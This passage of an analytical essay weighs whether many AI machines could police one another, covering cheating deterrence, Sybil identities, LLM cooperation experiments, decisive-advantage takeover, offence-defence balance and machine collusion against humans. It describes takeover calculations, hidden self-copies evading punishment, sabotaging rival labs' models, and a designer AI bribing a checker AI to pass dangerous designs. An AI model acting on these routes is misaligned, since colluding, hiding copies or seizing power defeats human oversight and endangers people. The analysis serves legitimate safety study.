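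A player who cheats once gains 2 straight away, receiving 5 instead of 3. If the others catch it, it loses 2 in every later round, receiving 1 instead of 3. Weighted by *d*, those later losses add up to 2 × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals 2 × *d*/(1 − *d*). Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

2 ≤ *q* × 2 × *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1/*q*

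*d* has to be at least 0.5 when detection is certain, and at least 0.83 when the others catch only one cheat in five. The minimum also rises with the gain from cheating. If that gain were 20 instead of 2, with the same one-in-five chance of detection, *d* would have to be at least about 0.98. The calculation would not apply to a breach that won everything at once and left nobody able to punish it.

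Two machines that trade thousands of times a day will hardly discount the next round, which is only seconds away, but this helps them meet the condition only if they also detect cheating quickly. Suppose a machine can cheat for *n* rounds before anyone notices, and then loses all cooperation for good. Cheating is unprofitable only if *dⁿ* is at least 0.5. If detection takes a year, the machine must value its dealings a year from now at least half as much as today's, however many deals it makes in between. A machine that expects a newer model to replace it within months might not value them that much.

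Wrongful punishment also weakens the deterrent, because an honest machine that expects to lose its reputation soon anyway has little reason to protect it. Let *e* be the chance that the others mistakenly condemn an honest machine in a given round. The condition then becomes *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q* − 2*e*). With *q* at 0.2, raising *e* from 0 to 0.05 raises the required *d* from 0.83 to 0.91. When *e* is 0.1, the required *d* reaches 1, and the threat of punishment no longer works for any machine that discounts the future at all. In Brin's scheme, which rewards informers, the rate of wrongful punishment may matter as much as the share of cheats who escape. Lighter penalties, such as a temporary boycott, would make each mistake less harmful but would also deter less.

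### Copies and new names

The condition above assumes that the other machines will recognise a cheat when they next meet it, but a program may be able to return under another name. If the others catch one cheat in five, and half of those caught reappear with an identity that nobody connects to the old one, the effective value of *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and *d* has to be at least 0.91.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), as strangers were beginning to trade online. In their model, players meet in changing pairs, play the prisoner's dilemma, and can drop their names and return as newcomers. If everyone cooperated with newcomers, a player could cheat, change its name and cheat again. The players can defend themselves by treating newcomers badly until they have built up a good record. A cheat who changes its name then faces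 this treatment again, but so does every honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does much better while names are free. They proposed charging for names, or having a trusted body issue each participant one permanent name.

Copying is a harder problem than renaming. Before a risky breach, a machine could copy itself, register the copy as an unrelated newcomer and give it its resources. If the machine cares more about some goal than about its own survival, it loses little when the others shut it down, because the copy will keep pursuing that goal. A machine could also create fifty copies that praise one another, build up good records over a year and then cheat together. This kind of trick is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can practically always pose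 as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources.

Brin accepts that forgers will be able to fake any identity that consists only of a code. He considers recording identities on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter, but notes that it seems secure according to theories that AIs might surpass. He therefore proposes a physical kernel, kept in a piece of hardware with a publicly trusted host. A machine that wanted a new name would need another piece of hardware and another trusted host, so the kernel works like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's analysis.

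A rich machine might easily afford the fee. It could buy a thousand computers and apply for a thousand names. Hosts would have to discover that all the applicants were the same machine, and Douceur's result suggests that they could not do so reliably without a central register. Brin would rather avoid rule by a central agency, but Guy Huntington, an identity consultant whose work Brin discusses in WIRED, assumes that a major institution will have to run the register. Huntington has also considered arrangements like an ant colony, with many copies serving one larger entity. If the whole colony had one name, a breach by any copy would damage the standing of all of them, so the colony would have good reason to keep its members honest. An entity could still avoid blame by splitting off an undeclared copy, so somebody would also have to search for such copies.

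The boycott has a similar gap, because an unregistered machine needs only a few partners willing to trade without checking its identification, just as thieves need only a few buyers for stolen goods. Brin would encourage machines to report anyone who refuses to show identification. That would shrink the black market if the rewards for informing were worth more than the trade.

### Reputation among beings that live for ages

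In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec thought that reputation could keep a good deal of order among the Exes in space, even without a register or a court. He estimated that a human can keep up personal relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex would have a memory more like a credit bureau's, with room for billions. Trustworthy Exes would therefore find it much easier than cheats to take part in exchanges and joint ventures.

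The repeated game partly supports him. A very long life tends to raise *d*, because there is more future to lose. A long and widely shared memory raises the penalty, because a machine that cheats one partner loses the others too. If a machine deals with ten partners in every round and cheats one of them, with a one-in-five chance that all ten learn of it, its losses are ten times as large and the required *d* falls from 0.83 to about 0.33. The advantage disappears if the machine cheats all ten in the same round, so reputation protects less well against a large betrayal planned in advance than against small ones.

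A reputation is useful only if past behavior predicts future behavior. Moravec's Exes redesign themselves at will, so an Ex with an honest record may since have replaced its motives. Moravec imagined that each Ex would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles while the rest of its design changed, partly to preserve its integrity. A partner that could inspect the constitution could predict the Ex's behavior better than one that knew only its record. Moravec also expected Exes to absorb one another and swap parts of their minds, which would make reputations harder to interpret. If a trusted Ex absorbed a notorious cheat, the others would have to guess which of the two now made the decisions.

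In the same pages, Moravec wrote that an Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be "eaten", and another would use its matter and useful thoughts for its own purposes. He apparently saw no conflict between this and the importance of reputation. An Ex could deal scrupulously with partners who had something to offer, absorb those who did not, and still keep an excellent reputation among the survivors.

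### Whether machines would want to take part

Michael Anissimov, a writer on advanced AI, responded to Brin's 2009 essay by arguing that Brin treated machines too much like people. He said AIs might not care if humans invited them to join society. The human wish to belong is complex and took millions of years to evolve in social groups. Anissimov thought that a huge range of possible minds would lack it, and that no AI would have it unless designers studied it closely and built it in.

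The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, a post that shares its title with Moravec's 1988 book, offered an answer. The writer was probably J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who had published a book on machine ethics. The post mentions the writer's own book on the subject, and Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the institute's president in 2009 and 2010. The writer accepted what Anissimov had written about motives but thought it made little difference. He expected the advantages of belonging to civilisation to be so great that the machines would have "no other rational choice", whether or not they felt gratitude.

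The two men agreed that machines might have no social feelings, but disagreed about whether self-interest could replace those feelings. Hall makes a good case where trade is concerned. Almost any goal takes materials, tools and knowledge, which specialists can usually supply more cheaply than a machine can make them itself. A machine that cared only about proving theorems would still need chips and electricity.

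Hall's argument is weaker on honesty. The benefits of civilisation go to anyone others believe to be honest, including undiscovered cheats. A purely self-interested machine will keep the rules only if it is likely enough to be caught and cares enough about the future. Hall's premise may also hold less well for machines than for people. Humans depend on one another partly because nobody can learn every trade or be in two places at once. A machine that can copy itself a thousand times and train each copy in a different trade could get many of the benefits of civilisation from its own copies.

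In *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman accepted that more intelligent agents may be better at finding cooperation that benefits all sides. But they argued that whether cooperation is the best choice depends on the circumstances, above all on the balance of power, because an agent that can safely take what others have may gain more by taking it than by trading. They also argued that greater intelligence does not by itself give an agent kinder aims. If they are right, Hall's claim of "no other rational choice" holds only while other machines can retaliate.

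A participant in the thread *Friendlier AI through politics* on the forum LessWrong raised a different problem. Brin's great minds compete politely under civil rules, so they must already have accepted that they will not use force on one another. Designing machines that accept this is a large part of the problem that Brin hoped to avoid. Brin could reply that laws also restrain people who would like to break them, but laws do this because enough other people are willing to enforce them. A society of machines would need a similar core of members who keep the peace without being threatened, and Moravec's built-in police clause would roughly supply this. The two proposals may therefore need each other, with built-in motives providing the first honest machines and rivalry catching those whose motives fail.

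Brin expects cheating even under this system. In his blog post he called it "a law of nature" and expected that some AI would try to become Skynet or flood the world with its offspring. As a last resort, he hopes that very intelligent machines will notice that the only civilisation ever to create AI had open competition, and will choose the same arrangement for themselves. That is a good reason for machines that want to keep inventing new minds, but it would hardly persuade machines that don't. Brin himself has imagined that bright machines might refuse to design successors that would make them obsolete.

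### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test how existing AI systems treat cheats. Most of their experiments borrow from economics, where the standard test is a public goods game. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, describes a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, or 1.6 to the group, so a selfish player gives nothing. In one condition, players then see what the others gave and may spend a token to take three from another player. People give more when they can be punished this way.

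*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar game among language models of several sizes, with and without a punishment stage. By its estimate, the punishment stage raises people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. The models did not reproduce this human pattern. One with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly punished low contributors. Others also punished generous contributors, as Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter had found people doing in some societies in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). When generous players are punished too, the threat of punishment no longer encourages anyone to contribute.

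The models also showed no sign of revenge. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and +0.12 at every size. This is partly good for mutual policing, because human punishers often hold back for fear of reprisals. But deterrence also depends on agents remembering what happened to them and changing their conduct, so agents that hardly react to the previous round would be hard to deter and would police others poorly.

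In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models repeatedly chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Some models reached a high level of cooperation and sustained it. Others cooperated inconsistently, cooperated less over time, or kept to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to free-ride, while some conventional models cooperated well. This is evidence against the hope that clearer thinking leads machines to cooperate. The reasoning models may still have reasoned well, because free-riding can be the rational choice for a selfish player when the game is short and sanctions are weak.

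Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested reputation more directly in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). In their game, an agent sees how a recipient has treated others and decides how much to give it, and the recipient gets double that amount. The richer half of each generation survives, and newcomers learn from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richest, followed by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and then OpenAI's GPT-4o. When agents could also spend some of their own resources to take resources away from others, the Claude groups became richer still, and the other two gained nothing. Results also varied considerably between runs of the same model, so a given society of agents could not be relied on to develop working sanctions.

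Evidence on punishment from two-player games is more encouraging. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 was especially unforgiving in the prisoner's dilemma and never cooperated again after the other player defected once. The condition on *d* assumes this kind of permanent punishment. The danger is that a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good, although GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

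*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested whether models respond to how long a game is likely to last, using prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. When that chance was 75 per cent, *d* could be no higher than 0.25, well below the 0.5 that cooperation requires even with certain detection. Google's model largely stopped cooperating, as the theory predicts for a selfish player. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, and hostile players exploited them badly. Hall's argument describes machines like Google's, which would behave well only while they had an incentive to.

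The players in these games can see who cheated, so the experiments don't test the hardest part of Brin's scheme, which is identifying cheaters. No agent could hide a breach, copy itself or come back under a new name. The models were also small or are now out of date, and stronger ones may behave differently.

Brin's proposal also differs from the public goods games in that punishers would earn a reward instead of paying to punish. People can supply the rewards as long as they own the computers and power stations. After that, the machines would have to fund the rewards themselves, and each would be better off if the others paid.

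## Whether the law-abiding could stop a rogue or a would-be ruler

Exposing a cheat achieves little if the cheat is stronger than everyone who wants to punish it combined. Mutual policing therefore needs two physical conditions as well as good rules. First, no machine must be strong enough to beat all the others together, since it could then ignore the rules or write its own. Second, a few rogues must not be able to do more damage than the rest can contain.

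Machines that could stop a would-be ruler might still be unable to stop a rogue. If a hundred well-defended machines had equal strength, none could conquer the rest, but any of them might still release a plague. Moravec's antitrust clauses guard only against conquest, and they restrain only companies that obey them.

### One project or the whole economy

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for one agent to overcome all its rivals combined. Whether the first very capable machine would gain one depends largely on how fast machines improve once they can improve themselves. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this for several weeks in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for.

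Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself might go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. As long as each splitting atom set off fewer than one other on average, the reaction died down. When the team pulled a control rod out a little further, the average rose to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold. He also noted that chimpanzee brains are similar in design to ours and about a third the size, yet only humans have built cities. If modest changes to a mind can matter so much, a project slightly ahead of its rivals might cross the threshold alone and be too far ahead to catch before any of them followed.

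Hanson agreed that growth might speed up enormously, as it had with farming and again with industry, but he asked why one project would keep the gains. Britain industrialised first and grew rich and powerful, but it never came close to overcoming everyone else, and Germany and the United States caught up within a century. New methods spread through trade, copying and people changing jobs. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improved one another so quickly that it planned to take over the world economy. He thought Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California had tried something similar in the 1960s, building computer tools partly to help it build better ones. Engelbart's team invented the mouse and much else now in everyday use, but other companies made most of the money.

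Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed because they had different views of what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky stressed a few deep insights into design, which one team might keep to itself, while Hanson stressed the mass of detailed knowledge a mind must acquire, which nobody can gather quickly alone. AI development since then has looked more like Hanson's picture. Ability has come largely from huge amounts of data and computing, and several companies have reached similar levels within months of one another. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his argument is about what happens once machines do most of the research.

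In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the speed of a system's improvement as the design effort going into it divided by how hard it is to improve. When a machine supplies most of the effort itself, the effort grows with its ability. If the difficulty stays the same, the machine improves exponentially. If the difficulty rises in step with its ability, the machine improves at a steady rate.

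Bostrom also looked at past technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the Americans launched a satellite about four months after Sputnik. If followers usually trail by months or a few years, a machine that went from human level to far beyond it in a week would almost certainly do so alone, while several projects would probably go through the same change together if it took a decade. Bostrom argued that one power may well win and would be likely to use its advantage. The United States did not try to conquer the world while only it had the bomb, but he thought this partly reflected human caution and disagreement inside governments, which might not restrain a machine.

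### What a lead of a few months is worth

A simple sum shows how much depends on speed. Suppose every developer's capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead of the rest. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as each rival:

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
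| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

To beat five equally capable rivals combined, the leader must be more than five times as capable as each of them. A three-month lead gives that margin only if capability doubles in less than about 1.3 months, so doubling every month is enough, but doubling every four months or every year is not.

This treats capability as power, which can overstate or understate a machine's advantage. A machine eight times as good at designing weapons still has to build them with the factories and electricity it can get. But a machine only slightly ahead might find a way to shut down all its rivals' computers in one night.

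Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (January 2026) that a leader can pull away only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over its nearest competitor. He uses "monotheism" for a world with one ruling AI and "polytheism" for one with many of roughly equal power. Today's developers often take three to six months to train a new model, so a leader three months ahead might be at most one generation ahead.

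Millidge also expects diminishing returns. Each equal reduction in a language model's errors takes about twice the resources of the one before, and new chips and power stations take months or years to build, no matter how intelligent the planner is. If doubling a machine's capability less than doubles the speed at which it improves itself, its capability grows more slowly than exponentially. Its lead over rivals may then stay the same in months while the ratio of its capability to theirs shrinks towards one.

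These reasons depend on how companies develop AI now, and Millidge admits that this may change. A machine might learn new skills as it works, as people do, without anyone training a successor from scratch. It could also improve the ordinary software around its model much faster than it could improve the model itself. He says he leans only weakly toward thinking that a runaway lead won't happen.

The evidence on how close developers are mostly supports him. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. The gap between the first and tenth models fell from 11.9 to 5.4 per cent in a year, and the top two were only 0.7 per cent apart. In January 2026 Millidge described the leading companies as seemingly neck and neck. But the ranking compares only released models. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before selling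 it, and a runaway lead would begin in those months. The companies also compete under human laws, so their closeness is weak evidence about machines subject to no government.

A leader would also have to convert its lead into power before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks this would take too long through elections, which are years apart, or by cornering a market. Breaking into rival laboratories would probably be quickest. The leader could delete their models, or insert small errors in their code that made each new model slightly worse without anyone knowing why. Computer security at the time may therefore determine whether a short lead is decisive.

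He concludes from this that good security at every laboratory would stop a dangerous machine from disabling its rivals, but would also stop a trustworthy one from disabling a dangerous rival. Anyone who fears a single ruler more than a world of many powers has a reason to join the race even without hope of winning, because a smaller gap gives the winner less time to use its lead. That reasoning would make more developers hurry at the stage when they most need to check that their machines will keep any rules at all.

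Even if nobody gains a decisive advantage on Earth, Millidge expects another opportunity to arise in space. He thinks distant regions would be easy to defend once a machine had settled them. A machine that could stop others from launching probes, perhaps by controlling most of the Sun's energy, could claim nearly everything beyond the solar system without destroying anyone. It would have to keep up the blockade for thousands or even millions of years. This matters for Moravec's Exes, who live in space and have no police clause to protect them.

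### Rivals that combine

A machine might also come to rule gradually. A larger power can invest more, so it may grow faster. Large human organisations tend to slow down as managers pursue their own interests and messages get lost, but Millidge thinks an AI could coordinate its parts much better and keep benefiting from its size for longer.

Millidge thinks the leader would still fail, mainly because the others would combine. His example is multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which each player builds an empire. When one player pulls ahead, the others usually recognize the threat and ally against it. The leader can beat any one of them but not several at once. Millidge thinks a similar balance among machines could survive even large shocks, as long as they understand the danger as well as the players do.

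Numbers can make a coalition very strong. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a rule for battles in which every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon. Under the rule, a side's strength is proportional to the quality of its weapons and to the square of their number. Suppose a leader and its five rivals each have a thousand drones, and the leader's are eight times as good. The leader is then eight times as strong as any one rival, which is more than the rivals' separate strengths added together. But if the five fight together, they have five times as many drones as one rival and are 25 times as strong, so they would easily defeat the leader. If the leader fought them one after another, it would defeat all five and still have about three fifths of its drones.

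Coalitions have often failed because their members did not act together. In 1805 Austria and Russia fought Napoleon while Prussia hesitated. He beat them at Austerlitz that December and crushed Prussia in October 1806, when it had little help nearby. His enemies won decisively only in 1813, when Austria, Prussia, Russia and Sweden all fought him at Leipzig.

Machines might do better, since they could negotiate in seconds, and a police clause would stop any of them from hanging back as Prussia did. But they would first have to notice the danger. Players of *Civilization* can see the map, but a machine could hide how capable it had become or buy computing under other names. It might also offer some of the others a share of the winnings, in which case the danger would come more from collusion than from strength.

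Even a successful balance of power might not be peaceful. In the games Millidge describes, the players usually end up in two large alliances of almost equal strength that fight each other for the rest of the game. He suggests that real machines could agree to divide resources according to their relative power, because they want other things besides beating one another. That would end the fighting, but a party with little power would receive little.

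*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the governance magazine Palladium, goes further and argues that no single ruler could last even without rivals. A ruler of the whole world has to divide the work among parts of itself, and those parts acquire interests of their own. A military branch and an industrial branch may share the same ultimate values and still compete for the same steel. An outside enemy would give the parts a reason to cooperate, but a world ruler has no such enemy. The essay also points to researchers' two decades of failed attempts to design an agent that provably keeps its goals and its unity.

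This is a reasonable doubt about a permanent singleton, but failing to prove that an agent would stay unified does not show that it would fall apart. The doubt also gives little reassurance to anyone relying on mutual policing. A ruler that broke up after fifty years would have had fifty years to destroy the machines that kept the old rules. Its quarrelling parts would not restore those rules, and according to the essay they would live by "the law of the jungle".

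### When a machine would gamble for everything

A machine may try to take over without being sure of winning. In a 2010 paper on the drives that advanced AI systems might share, Carl Shulman treats attacking as a choice that depends on the chance of success and on what the machine could have without attacking.

Suppose a machine can either safely keep a share *s* of the world's resources or try to seize everything. The attempt has a chance *p* of success, and the machine loses everything if it fails. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, it will gamble whenever *p* is greater than *s*. A machine with a safe tenth of the world would therefore try to take over as soon as it thought its chance was better than 10 per cent, even if it expected to fail nearly nine times in ten.

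If the value of resources grows with their square root, a tenth of the world is worth √0.1, or about 0.32, times as much as the whole. A machine with a tenth would then try to seize the rest only if its chance of success were above 32 per cent. If its tenth gave it 99 per cent of what it wants, it would need a chance above 99 per cent. So a balance of power is much safer among machines with modest wants, and designers might do more for peace by limiting what machines want than by making their shares exactly equal.

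Dividing power among more machines helps less than one might expect, because each has less to lose by fighting. If a hundred machines have 1 per cent each, the threshold chance of winning that makes war worthwhile falls to 1 per cent for linear values and 10 per cent for square-root values. Each machine's chance of winning also falls. If a hundred equal machines fought until one was left, each would have a 1 per cent chance, so a machine with linear values would be indifferent between fighting and keeping its share in peace. A slight edge, such as the advantage of surprise, would make it prefer war.

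But this leaves out the losses from fighting. Moravec expected warfare among machines in space to be rare because, he told Platt, "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." If a war would destroy half of what the winner hoped to gain, a machine that holds a tenth of the resources and values them linearly needs a 20 per cent chance of winning, rather than 10, for fighting to be worthwhile. If a bystander then has an even chance of taking what is left from the exhausted winner, the machine needs a 40 per cent chance.

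Moravec's argument is strong for a wasteful war between equals with third parties watching. It is weaker for a surprise attack on everyone at once, which leaves no third party, or for a break-in that captures a rival's computers undamaged. It hardly applies to fights with the very weak, since crushing them wastes little energy.

Fear can also start a war. The calculation assumes that the machine's share is safe if it does nothing. If it expects a rival to have an even chance of taking that share first, peace is worth only half as much, and the threshold for a machine with a tenth share that it values linearly drops to 5 per cent. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a similar danger between states. From the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear missiles on submarines that the other side could not find, so neither could escape retaliation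 by striking first. Bostrom imagined that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then have survived almost unharmed, and each side's fear of the other striking first might have driven them to war.

A machine could hide copies of itself in many places, much as nuclear powers hide missiles on submarines. It would then be hard to destroy in one blow, and its rivals would gain less by attacking first. But hidden copies would also protect a rogue from the police. If the others could not be sure of finding every copy, an outlaw could lose most of its computers and come back later, so it would no longer lose everything in a failed takeover. Suppose a machine holds a tenth of the world's resources, values resources linearly, and knows it would still have 5 per cent of the world's resources after a failed attempt. It will gamble once its chance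 of success passes about 5.3 per cent. Measures that make machines feel secure thus also make them harder to punish, and a society of machines would have to decide how to balance security against the ability to punish.

### Containing the harm a few rogues can do

If no machine can conquer the rest but some still turn destructive, the harm they can do depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that this balance can shift as both sides spend more. Strategists had often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs three million dollars to beat a defender who spends one million, it needs six million to beat one who spends two million.

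In their computer security example, more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a system contains ten unknown flaws. The attacker and the defender search separately, and each finds flaws at random. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each finds one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero.

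Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in invasions. Attackers need to outnumber defenders at the point where they break through. The traditional rule of thumb is three to one. When armies are small, the defender cannot guard the whole front, so the attacker can concentrate on a gap. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole front.

This is good news for the law-abiding, who could pool their searches and share every repair. But in the ten-flaw example, even if they found nine flaws and a rogue found only five, there would still be an even chance that the rogue had found the one they missed. They would need to find nearly every flaw, and keep doing so as new software brought new ones. It would help if both sides used similar tools, because they would then tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe showed benefits the defender. In Moravec's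 plan, companies that thought alike might all make the same mistake about the law, but here their similarity to a rogue would be an advantage.

Missile defence may never reach the point where more spending by both sides helps the defender. If each interceptor has a one-in-two chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through. One gets through out of four, and a hundred out of four hundred, so the damage grows as both sides build more. To prevent this, the defender would need to surround the target with an almost solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and attack several targets in turn, but they were far from certain.

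The worst case may be one where neither attack nor defence is much easier than the other. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier, since a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack is much easier, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. In between, both states need large arsenals to deter each other, and any war that breaks out is large. If machines fought each other, a short war might be no better for humans than a long one if it destroyed the power stations and farms people depended on.

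Balance also depends on who has the better technology, but staying ahead of any rogue may not always be enough to protect the law-abiding. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very good program for predicting how proteins behave, which might still not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker program had designed. And when a field comes close to the best performance possible, the leaders have little advantage left over those behind them. Whether they can defend themselves then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Machines that outlive several generations of technology might reach that point in many fields.

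### Weapons that copy themselves

Self-replication makes containment harder still. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines differ from earlier weapons because they can copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once". He also thought destructive uses of nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, would be far easier to create than useful ones.

If a rogue robot made one copy of itself a day, and each copy did the same, there would be about a thousand after ten days and a million after twenty. Suppose the law-abiding machines could destroy a hundred thousand a day. They would win easily if they started on the tenth day, but by the twentieth they would be too late. The number of defenders therefore matters less than how soon they notice the rogue. The law-abiding can copy themselves too, but they start later and have to avoid stripping the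 land and materials they are trying to protect. Physical robots would probably double much more slowly, since each needs metal, parts and energy, but a program can copy itself as fast as it finds computers to run on.

Bostrom considered what would happen if anyone could easily cause mass destruction. Nuclear bombs turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom imagined instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a battery. Nearly everyone would have refrained, but he thought that more than one person in a million might not, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and that they would have destroyed enough cities to ruin civilisation.

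The people Bostrom called the "apocalyptic residual" are the hardest case for mutual policing because punishment does not deter them. The calculations on detection assumed a cheat that wants to keep trading afterwards. An attacker that does not mind being destroyed would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught. If there were ten billion capable machines and one in a million became destructive each year, there would be ten thousand such attackers a year. The other machines could probably contain them if each attacker needed a large factory to do serious harm, but would have to stop every one if any of them could start an epidemic with ordinary laboratory supplies.

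Bostrom guessed that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require, and it might be only one. He thought that only a radical remaking of human nature could do much better. But designers choose at least some of a machine's goals. If Moravec's built-in laws worked almost perfectly, they might reduce the number of destructive machines much further than any education or policing could reduce the number of destructive people. The laws would have to fail in very few of billions of machines, however, and Moravec himself expected some failures.

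If threats of punishment fail, someone has to stop the attacker beforehand. Bostrom described what this might take among humans: everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, computers would monitor the recordings, and officers would step in when they saw something suspicious. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person a year, in total less than 1 per cent of the world's income. Among machines, the equivalent would be the right to inspect one another's memory and running programs at any time. This might work better than cameras, which can't film a plan that exists only in a human's head, because a machine's plans have to be stored somewhere, even if others find them hard to read.

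Such inspection would threaten the balance of power. Inspectors who could read a machine's memory would learn its defences, and so how to attack it. Giving the job to one trusted inspector would limit the leaks but give that machine a great advantage over the rest. Bostrom presented his hypothesis partly as a reason to take a unipolar world order more seriously. The easier it becomes for one rogue to cause a disaster, the more closely the others have to watch, and the nearer a society of equals comes to having a single ruler.

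### AI in attack and defence so far

Most of the evidence concerns computer security, and it shows both attackers and defenders gaining. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in large programs. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Three months later Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers succeeded in only a few cases.

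A tool that finds flaws for a defender will also find them for an intruder, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. The term "offence-defence balance" may be too loose to settle which side is ahead. People use it for the likelihood of attacks, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the work, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which recommends shifting the balance towards defence whichever side it favours now.

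Defenders gain from better tools only if they use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organisations that lag behind in security, and notes that the defender's eventual advantage assumes someone pays for the defence. If a machine discovers a software repair but a hospital never installs it, the hospital is no safer. A society of machines might do better than human companies, since each machine would have reason to protect its own software and could install a repair within minutes. Systems that people still ran might get repairs last, unless a machine looked after them.

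Defenders seem worse off in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. After finding a treatment, people still have to mass-produce it and deliver it to billions, which takes months even when all goes well. An epidemic that killed most humans might do little direct harm to machines that could run the power stations themselves. Such machines could therefore stop every threat to one another and still fail to stop the epidemic.

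## Whether machines would side with one another instead

Moravec's police clause and Brin's rewards both depend on machines acting against any machine that harms people. But machines that can work together to stop a rogue can also work together for their own benefit. They might agree to ignore harm to humans, or to take what humans have and divide it. Some critics think greater intelligence would make such a pact easier to reach and keep.

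### Yudkowsky's twenty machines

Yudkowsky made this objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He thought that if twenty superintelligent machines with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate with one another but not with people. Any deal needs trust, and he expected the machines to establish it by reasoning about one another's code. Humans could not take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

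He also described a case with only two machines, one that designs microscopic machinery and one that checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants a universe full of staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains far more by approving the design than by reporting it. Although their goals differ, each machine prefers half the universe to what it would get under human supervision.

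A reader commenting on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares humanity to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial powers against each other. The powers understand each other better than the leader understands either, so they see through the scheme. The comparison is fair, but weak countries have sometimes survived in this position. Siam kept its independence between British Burma and French Indochina partly because both empires wanted a buffer between them, though it lost a great deal of territory to them.

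### Programs that read each other

Yudkowsky's claim about code rests on a branch of game theory that starts from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating always scores more (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both cheat, 5 and 0 if only one does). In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player instead submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves.

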